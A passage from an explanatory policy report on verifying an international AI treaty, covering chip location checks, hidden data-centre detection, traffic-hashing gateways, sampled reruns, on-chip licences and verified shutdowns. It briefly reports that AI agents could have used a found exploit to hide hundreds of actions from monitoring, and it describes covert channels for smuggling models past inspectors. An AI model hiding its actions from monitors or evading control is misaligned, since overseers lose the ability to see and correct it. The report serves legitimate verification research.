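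An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be stolen, broken or disconnected for security, so the treaty would need a rule on how long a chip may stay silent before someone has to inspect it. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because another device could answer in the chip's place if an engineer extracted the key.

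*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, made an early case for delay checks. It found them harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though less precise, and estimated that a scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate was for export controls, where one government can run the servers and trust the results. Under a treaty, the United States and China would each want a trusted server near the other's data centres, and would have to protect it from the host.

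Precision is a bigger problem. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a finding by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km). That is good enough to show that a chip has not left Malaysia for China, but it would not reveal that someone had moved the chip from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same city. Placing the landmark server inside the building would only partly solve this, because even a tenth of a millisecond of uncertainty in the chip's response time is equivalent to 15 km.

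Inspectors can confirm which building a chip is in by visiting it. CSET recommends relying mainly on signal checks, which it found more cost-effective, with a small number of physical inspections. A treaty between rivals would need a higher proportion of physical inspections than export controls do. Live video tours would be cheaper than visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that operators could stage them or use AI to fake the video.

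### Chip tracking in late 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, already does some of this. Customers install the software on their servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It works on Nvidia's last three generations of chips, and on the newest two it can also confirm cryptographically that the parts are genuine.

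On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence program. It also promised physical checks after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. Voltgrid News adds that the company gave no start date. The 100,000 chips are about half a percent of the world's stock.

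The announcement was a change of position for the industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

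The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass the package.

The March 2026 version gives the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lets it choose among methods that include signal checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The IAEA makes some of its nuclear inspections at random times, which supports this objection. The bill also does not require remote control of chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the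 bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause stating that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

A treaty could use Fleet Intelligence's technology, but not under its current arrangement. The software sends data to an American company for the benefit of American auditors, and China would hardly accept that for chips on its own territory. It also runs on servers that the customer controls, and does not cover Huawei chips. An international version would need software that both sides had inspected and a register that neither side ran alone.

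### Moving chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues would make counting easier by having parties move every registered cluster into a declared facility within the same 120 days. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Under the draft, parties should also avoid keeping other kinds of computer in the same building, and the technical body can tell a party to merge its sites further if it has too many to monitor. Smaller groups of chips may stay where they are, as long as nobody links them together or rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring.

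If chips are concentrated, inspectors have fewer buildings to visit, and any large group of chips found elsewhere is a violation, whatever it is computing. The draft cites a similar rule in START I, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that each side could tell them apart. Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a government breaks its promises. Governments might refuse to concentrate their chips partly because this would also make their data centres easier targets in a war.

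The timetable looks optimistic. Three eight-chip H100 servers are enough to exceed the 16-chip limit, so universities, hospitals, banks and small companies would have to hand over equipment or rent space in a declared facility. Those facilities would need spare power and cooling within four months, and new data centres take much longer than that to build. Chips could also go missing during such a large move. A treaty could reduce the disruption by registering small clusters where they are and moving only those that inspectors cannot reach.

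Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, an approach some favour because these chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power. They say the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster large enough for a forbidden training run is just as dangerous however many other chips are declared.

### Searching for hidden sites

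To estimate how many chips a country could hide, Koopmanschap and Barten start with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It also used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the data centres that house about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

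Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, however, because a government could also take chips from a company that is known to own them, and inspectors who know a chip's owner do not necessarily know which building it is in.

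The parties can search for data centres in satellite images, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, shows how the signs of a data centre become fainter as the site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
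| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor units | An ordinary business, or a shipping container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to notice.

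Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW when nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence is thin, coming from a single open study in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier on satellite images of known data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to give a failure rate.

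A high detection rate on known data centres does not show how many other buildings the classifier would wrongly flag. If it searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable site and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

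Electricity records would help to narrow the search because data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 large cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. The records are available only if the utility cooperates, and they may miss a site that generates its own power. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over. Vibration or noise sensors can help to confirm a suspected underground site, but only from close by. Intercepting communications is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

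If a government actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 hidden for most of a year could break even the most permissive bans proposed so far. A cluster of 10,000 would need years to break those bans, but only days to break the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues.

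A finished model can sometimes reveal what type of chip it was trained on. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue reported that published models can keep traces of the random numbers used to start training, and that these numbers depend on the type of chip. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* says his method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The method also linked six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are under strict American export controls.

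Inspectors could use such traces to challenge a party that had declared no chips of that type. But the traces do not show where the chips were, and some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Inspectors would also need the model's parameters, which a government running a secret project would not publish.

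### Why smaller sites will matter more

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a dangerous model needed a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents today, it would need 10,000 in just over two years and 1,000 in just over four. The parties would then have to search for sites that resemble a supermarket instead of ones that satellites can find.

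The necessary computation may not decline smoothly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another advance like that could make a treaty's thresholds out of date before the parties noticed. More efficient chips could have the same effect. If a new chip did twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

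With distributed training, a large project might no longer need large buildings. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work alone for longer and exchange less data, so the groups can be further apart. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such low-bandwidth training would let developers use smaller sites and even consumer hardware, which their analysis does not cover. Some of the sites might be declared. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one cloud provider can split its work among several, in different countries if necessary.

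The parties could respond by lowering the thresholds as algorithms improve. This works reasonably well for chips already on the register, because inspectors know where they are, but the number of sites to inspect grows quickly as the thresholds fall. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. Only some of these contain AI chips, but the comparison suggests how much the inspectors' work could grow. Lower thresholds would also make more hidden sites illegal without making them any easier to find.

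Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly to slow this decline. They argue that without such limits, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Nobody has measured how much a research ban would help. A treaty limited to technical standards would have no such ban, so its thresholds would lose their value faster.

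Builders, electricians and engineers all have to know something about a hidden data centre they work on, so they may reveal one that satellites miss. Several proposals would protect those who report one. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, published by Mangalorean.com. Such rewards suit smuggling by companies, but they would do less to expose a government's own project, because there may be no fine to share and the witness may have to leave the country to speak safely. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who might report them.

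Hidden chips would wear out too slowly to solve the problem. If a country hid 50,000 chips and lost 5 percent of them each year without replacing them, it would still have about 39,000 after five years. Over the same period, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than 200 if it kept falling threefold each year. That rate may not last, but even much slower progress would outpace the losses. Each year of untracked chip sales adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find, so governments have a reason to start recording sales, serial numbers and locations before they agree on a treaty.

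## How could inspectors check what a declared data centre is running?

A chip register helps inspectors find the chips but does not show what they are computing. The operator could show this by handing over its models, training data and code, but no company or government is likely to agree, because a rival could copy the models and some of the work may be military. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an operator prove that its work obeys the rules while revealing almost nothing else. Many of the devices needed for this do not exist yet, and few of the others have faced a determined attacker.

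### What the operator has to prove

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND whose lead author also wrote the study of nuclear inspections, divide the task into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that:

- the operator did the work it declared
- that work obeyed the rules
- the declared chips did no other large job
- nobody has a large group of undeclared chips

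An operator could fail the first check by claiming to answer customers' questions while training a model, or the second by honestly declaring a training run that used banned biological data. A cheat would pick the easiest check to defeat, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. The fourth check is the search for hidden sites, and the methods below mainly concern the other three.

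The RAND paper covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, because sampling and measurement errors could mask smaller jobs. For example, 5,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper's methods therefore suit the proposals that ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP better than the one by Scher and colleagues, which sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP.

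The rules also have to describe something measurable in a model, its data or its code. Inspectors can confirm that a model scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous knowledge, but someone else must decide whether that score makes the model safe.

### Power readings and network activity

The least intrusive method is to measure a data centre's activity without looking at its data. Training has a recognisable pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in that test were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested how well it works against operators who are. Even if the software were always right, inspectors would still not know whether the training it detected was permitted.

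Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors use measurements of the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compare that estimate with what the declared jobs needed. Inspectors would look for jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, or chips that used too much power.

This works only if inspectors know how efficiently a job should run. Suppose an operator says its training code achieves 30 percent of the chips' peak speed when it achieves 40 percent. The job would finish in three-quarters of the declared time, leaving a quarter of the site's capacity for something else. Measurement error could also hide undeclared work, just as it could hide extra chips at the site in the specimen declaration. Putting a sensor on every chip would reduce the error but require millions of sensors worldwide.

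### Recording the traffic

Network taps copy data as it travels between chips, servers or buildings. Inspectors could compare a random sample of this traffic with what the declared work should have produced. A tap close to the chips would reveal the most, but the connections there are often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Inspectors could learn little from encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

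The operator would also worry that the tap was a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, keep the devices off the internet, scan them and take apart a random sample.

A tap can send inspectors hashes instead of the data itself. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. In this arrangement, which cryptographers call a commitment, the operator keeps the file and inspectors hold its hash, so the operator cannot later substitute a different file without the inspectors noticing.

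Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their June 2026 design sends all outside traffic through a gateway, which handles each packet of data as follows:

1. It overwrites parts of the packet's address label, such as port numbers, that the operator could use to send coded messages. The replacements are random numbers that the operator and inspectors generate together, so neither side controls them.
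2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a code.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents, usually for a group of packets, and sends only the hash to the inspectors.

A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light between two fibres, gives the operator a copy of whatever goes to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. With similar splitters elsewhere in the gateway, each side can check the other's equipment without having to trust the other's processors.

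Inspectors could later choose a hash and ask the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the work and check that it produced the same hash. An inspector could work out a very short message from its hash by hashing all the likely messages and looking for a match. Hashing at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) together would make such guessing impractical.

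The paper contains calculations and a software simulation but no hardware test. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean up packets at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Even with very wasteful record-keeping, a site with 100,000 AI chips would need €22.5 million of hard drives to store a year's data, less than 1 percent of the cost of the site.

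One worrying estimate is of how much information an operator could hide in the answers a model gives to customers. Repeating the same work on AI chips can give slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden messages would total 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in 2026 that is meant to do this with little loss of speed.

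The gateway restricts what leaves the building but does not directly prevent secret work inside. A government could train a forbidden model, store it on the site's disks and collect it after withdrawing from the treaty. The design also relies on guards and inspectors to rule out every other route for getting data out, including radio signals and messages sent along power lines.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

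Inspectors could check an operator's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves a snapshot of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. If another computer starts from one snapshot and trains on the recorded data, it should arrive at approximately the next snapshot. Jia and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", and Yonadav Shavit adapted it to regulation in 2023.

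In Shavit's version, as Ansari describes it, software built into the chip periodically saves and hashes the model's parameters. Inspectors collect these logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's training transcript, its account of the whole run. The logs make it harder for the developer to invent a training history afterwards. But Shavit acknowledged that nobody had proved such transcripts secure, and a developer might still construct a false one that passes the tests.

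Zero-knowledge proofs would let an operator prove a statement about its computing work without handing over any of the data behind it. They are far too slow for large training runs, so Shavit proposed rerunning the work on a cluster that both sides trust. Under the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the operator controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and searches people on the way out. The computers can take in a large amount of data but can send out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

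To rerun the operator's work as closely as possible, the trusted cluster needs the same kind of chip that the operator used, but that chip may come from a supplier the inspectors suspect. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating the chip in software on trusted hardware would cost around 10,000 times as much. They suggest keeping the suspect chips under the inspectors' control and comparing some results with those from other hardware.

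Inspectors would not have to repeat everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* records at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the records are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance that all 300 are honest is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent were false, 3,200 checks would give a 96 percent chance.

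The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of records that are false, regardless of how many records there are. However, treaty limits apply to an amount of computing, which can be a small fraction of a large site's work. The specimen site, running all year at 40 percent of its peak speed, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One percent of that is twelve times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP disguised as permitted work, inspectors would need about 3,700 checks, assuming each record covers the same amount of computing.

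The formula depends on several other assumptions:

- **The operator cannot predict or alter the sample.** It must commit to all its records before inspectors choose which to check.
- **A check always exposes a false record.** If it succeeded only half the time, 300 checks would give a 78 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent.
- **Honest records always pass.** If rounding errors made one honest record in a thousand fail, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.
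- **The records cover all the work.** Inspectors cannot sample a job that the operator never recorded, so they also need power readings or traffic records.

### Attestation by the chip

An AI chip could sign statements about its identity and the work it has done, a process called attestation. If the chip runs only approved firmware, the firmware could certify that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

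These features could give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work, but manufacturers did not design them to withstand physical attacks by the chip's owner. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Another limitation, Ansari reports, is that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would.

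Software updates cannot fix flaws in the silicon itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The parties would also have to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it.

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), proposed by Petrie and colleagues, would use a separate "guarantee processor" to check what an AI chip is running. According to Ansari, this processor sits with the chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing between the chip and the outside. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and prove that the chip did not do certain kinds of work. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

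Engineers could build the guarantee processor from open designs that both sides can examine, which would be much harder for a whole AI chip. But the enclosure would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published measurements of how much the monitoring would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that achieving high physical security could take several years. They also doubt that governments would accept a device that determined compliance entirely on its own.

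### The Oxford scheme

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, combine several of these methods into a complete system. Their report, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms improve quickly, so a given amount of computing produces much more capable models.
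- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to regulate that secret work in detail.

In the Oxford scheme, equipment at the operator's site produces commitments to the code, data and results of each job. The operator sends the original material in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, then run the inspectors' tests. The inspectors never see the material. The scheme also hides the tests from the operator, who could otherwise train a model to pass them.

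The commitments could come from confidential computing on the chips or from trusted network equipment around them. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is an early attempt at the network version. If the parties used both, a cheat would have to defeat two systems with different weaknesses. In either case, inspectors would examine all the hardware and then monitor it continuously to prevent physical attacks.

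The neutral data centre would hold some of every party's most valuable and secret material, so spies would have a strong reason to break into it. Harack and colleagues say more research is needed to produce a realistic plan for securing it. They also suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons, because the devices are mobile and governments are especially secretive about them.

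### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues sort their methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to cover all four checks by itself, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The technical layers would add chip tracking or hardware that blocks forbidden work to deal with hidden sites.

| Layer | Evidence | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's work | The features still work when a hostile owner has the chip | Insecure chips may need replacing |
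| Network taps | Samples of the traffic between chips | Inspectors can read enough of the traffic | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings, with sampled reruns | Inspectors can predict how a declared job should behave | Small violations hide in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Someone who knows about a violation will report it | The project may use a few loyal people |
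| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Some of those involved cannot lie convincingly | Skilled liars may escape detection |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies can find out about a secret project | Other countries cannot easily check the claims |

The layers are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors would probably both send their evidence to the same trusted cluster for analysis, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both.

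The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Under the RAND proposal, staff could confidentially read parts of their employer's declaration and would regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. They might also reveal an attempt to tamper with a meter or chip. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know about a project. Baker and colleagues still count each as a full layer, but Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is too unreliable for an agreement to depend on.

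### How soon could any of this be ready?

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Where a mechanism has several versions, the table groups it by the version closest to use.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Versions that would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, workload classification, power monitoring, tracking chips through trade data, physical inspection, refusing cloud access, export controls, licensing based on company reports, controls on chip factories and their equipment | Classification that resists cheating, power monitoring that identifies AI, a full chip register, complete production controls, licensing enforced by hardware |
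| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip location checks, remote attestation, outside limits on cluster networks | Tamper-resistant location hardware, attestation that withstands a state, network limits built into chips |
| Needs research | Operation counters on chips, confidential computing to verify workloads, training transcripts, FlexHEG, off-switches in chips, remote disabling | Remote disabling that governments would accept |
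| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of a training run by several governments | |

Nine of the 20 methods are usable now in some form, but apart from physical inspection, they mostly help to monitor cooperative companies or restrict trade. Nearly all the methods that would let a rival government check what a chip had computed still need research. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so they may miss secret progress by governments or chip companies.

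Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy. On that schedule, work begun in April 2026 would make them widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari fears that by about 2032 chip manufacturing could have spread to too many places for a few governments to insist on such features, though that spread might take until 2036.

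Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work, and that a robust system for data centres is possible within a few years. Much of the difference comes from the type of hardware each source considers. New on-chip features can only be added in the next chip design, and operators must then replace their old chips. An external device can be attached to chips already in use, and older factories can make it while both sides watch. Harack and colleagues agree that new on-chip features would take years, and Ansari's list has no separate entry for devices that only record network traffic.

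The two estimates also measure different things. Ansari rates what engineers have publicly demonstrated, while Harack and colleagues estimate what could happen if powerful governments made a serious effort. Without that effort, they expect most AI computing to remain unverifiable.

Researchers disagree about whether the confidential computing already on sale is ready for treaty checks. Harack and colleagues think it could be introduced quickly if inspectors monitor the hardware. Ansari thinks this use still needs research, and Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break the current versions. The answer depends on whether outside monitoring can make up for weaknesses in the chip. Experts could test this by trying to break into a monitored site.

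The optimistic estimate of several months is more convincing for a single device than for a whole system. Cankaya and colleagues might build their gateway in that time, but inspectors would still need a secure place to rerun the work and a way to stop models leaking out through their answers. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having leading experts attack the equipment before mass production. This work had received little funding when they wrote. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s.

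## How could a data centre be shut down so that other countries can verify it?

Inspectors will sometimes be unable to tell what a data centre is computing, because a meter has failed, the host is obstructing them or nobody has developed a good enough method. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise Article VII of the MIRI draft, the operator must then power off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must continuously confirm that it stays off.

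Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can find out what a running chip is doing. A chip that is off draws no power and gives off no heat, and inspectors can check both without seeing any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A treaty could therefore include verified shutdowns long before reliable checks on running chips exist. However, a shutdown stops all work on the chips, including work the treaty permits.

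### Four ways to stop the chips

An operator can end a job in software and leave the machines on. If the chips need licences, the issuer can let the licences expire. Cutting the power to a hall stops every chip in it, whatever the chips are doing. The slowest option is to remove the chips and store or destroy them.

| Action | Time to take effect | Time to reverse | Main harm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
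| Stop a job | Minutes, if the controls work | Minutes | Work since the last saved copy | Usable now, but hard for outsiders to confirm |
| Let chip licences expire | Hours or days, depending on the licence | Minutes after renewal | All work on the chip stops | Firmware version perhaps within a year, special circuits only in future chips |
| Cut power | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Lost services, possible damage if done badly | Switches exist, but not in a form that other governments can check |
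| Remove or destroy chips | Weeks | Weeks if stored, never if destroyed | Loss of very expensive equipment | Usable now |

Stopping a job does the least damage but gives other governments the least evidence. The chips stay on, so the operator could restart the same job under another name. The model may also be able to get around the software meant to control it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two outside groups found an exploit that OpenAI's AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

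Cutting the power works on any chip, including the millions already in use, and no software can close a switch that someone has locked open by hand. Koopmanschap and Barten call complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. That is true only if the switches sit between the chips and the site's batteries and generators. If the specimen site could run its chips on its generators for 48 hours, it could perform nearly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after losing grid power, about seven times MIRI's training limit.

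Removing the servers protects against a host that expels the inspectors and switches everything back on, as North Korea did with its frozen reactor. But a team that removed 200 servers a day would need 25 days to clear the specimen site's 5,000. Destroying the chips is permanent and expensive. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the site's chips would be worth about $3 billion. Governments are unlikely to agree to destruction except after a serious breach, or for old chips that are worth little.

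### Chips that need a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), by the researcher James Petrie, sets out a detailed design for a chip that stops when its licence runs out. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would act as a dead man's switch, a device that stops a machine unless someone keeps authorising it. John Kennedy, a Republican senator who has his own shutdown bill, compares the idea to the cord that cuts a jet ski's engine when the rider falls off, according to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026). Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

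Each block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number, long enough that it will almost certainly never repeat.
2. The owner sends this number to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its "usage allowance".
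5. Every operation that passes through the block reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Each block controls something small but essential, such as an addition or the direction a data packet travels, so the chip's results become useless if even a few blocks stop.

The circuits take up very little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

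10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent of the chip

The large number of blocks is the main defence against physical attack. An attacker who bypassed 99.9 percent of them would still face ten working blocks on each chip, and would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips. The main design also contains no secret for an attacker to extract, because a public key can check signatures but cannot make them.

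The larger danger is a flaw that all the blocks share, such as a weakness in the signature method or a back door added during design. Petrie suggests mixing several types of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. Ansari points out another weakness, which is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective enclosure, whereas the guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design has one.

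Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has a billion dollars and no government backing. The most important case for a treaty is a government with physical access to the chips, which he treats as harder. That government might also have helped to design or manufacture the chips.

Off-switches still need development before one government could rely on them against another. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. A treaty would also need a different method for chips already in use.

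Petrie's earlier idea, offline licensing, might fill part of that gap. It puts the licence check in the chip's firmware instead of special circuits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have three fairly common features: they run only approved firmware, prevent the owner from reinstalling an older version, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Nvidia's public documents suggest the H100 has all three.

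Firmware is quicker to introduce but easier to defeat, because one successful attack on a chip's security hardware could bypass the check. The 2024 paper suggests that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat across thousands of chips. Owners could also decline to install the new firmware on chips they already have, so inspectors would need to confirm that it was installed.

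A licensing system could slow unlicensed chips instead of stopping them, which would let owners run tests and repairs. But slowing a large site is a poor substitute for shutting it down. If every chip at the specimen site ran at 1 percent of its normal speed, the site would still have the computing power of 1,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

### How long should a licence last?

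If licences are short, the chips stop soon after the authorisers refuse to renew them, but longer licences protect owners from accidents, such as a cut cable between the data centre and the licensing office. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and a backup way to deliver them, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device.

A large site could do a lot of computation before its allowance ran out. If the specimen site had just received three days' allowance when the authorisers decided to stop it, it could still perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. An owner might also save up allowance by leaving chips idle, unless the blocks limited how much could accumulate. The treaty would therefore also need a power switch for emergencies.

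Combining power switches with licences would make it difficult to restart a data centre without permission, which neither can do alone. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on. If a government expelled the inspectors and reconnected the electricity after a power cut, its chips would still need new licences.

Renewal would be a large but manageable computing task. With 10,000 blocks in each of 40,000 chips, the specimen site would need 400 million signatures for each renewal. The random numbers come to 6.4 gigabytes, which the site could send over its four main links in well under a second. Inspectors would have to monitor the licence connection like any other, because an operator could try to hide messages among the random numbers.

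### Who could withhold a licence?

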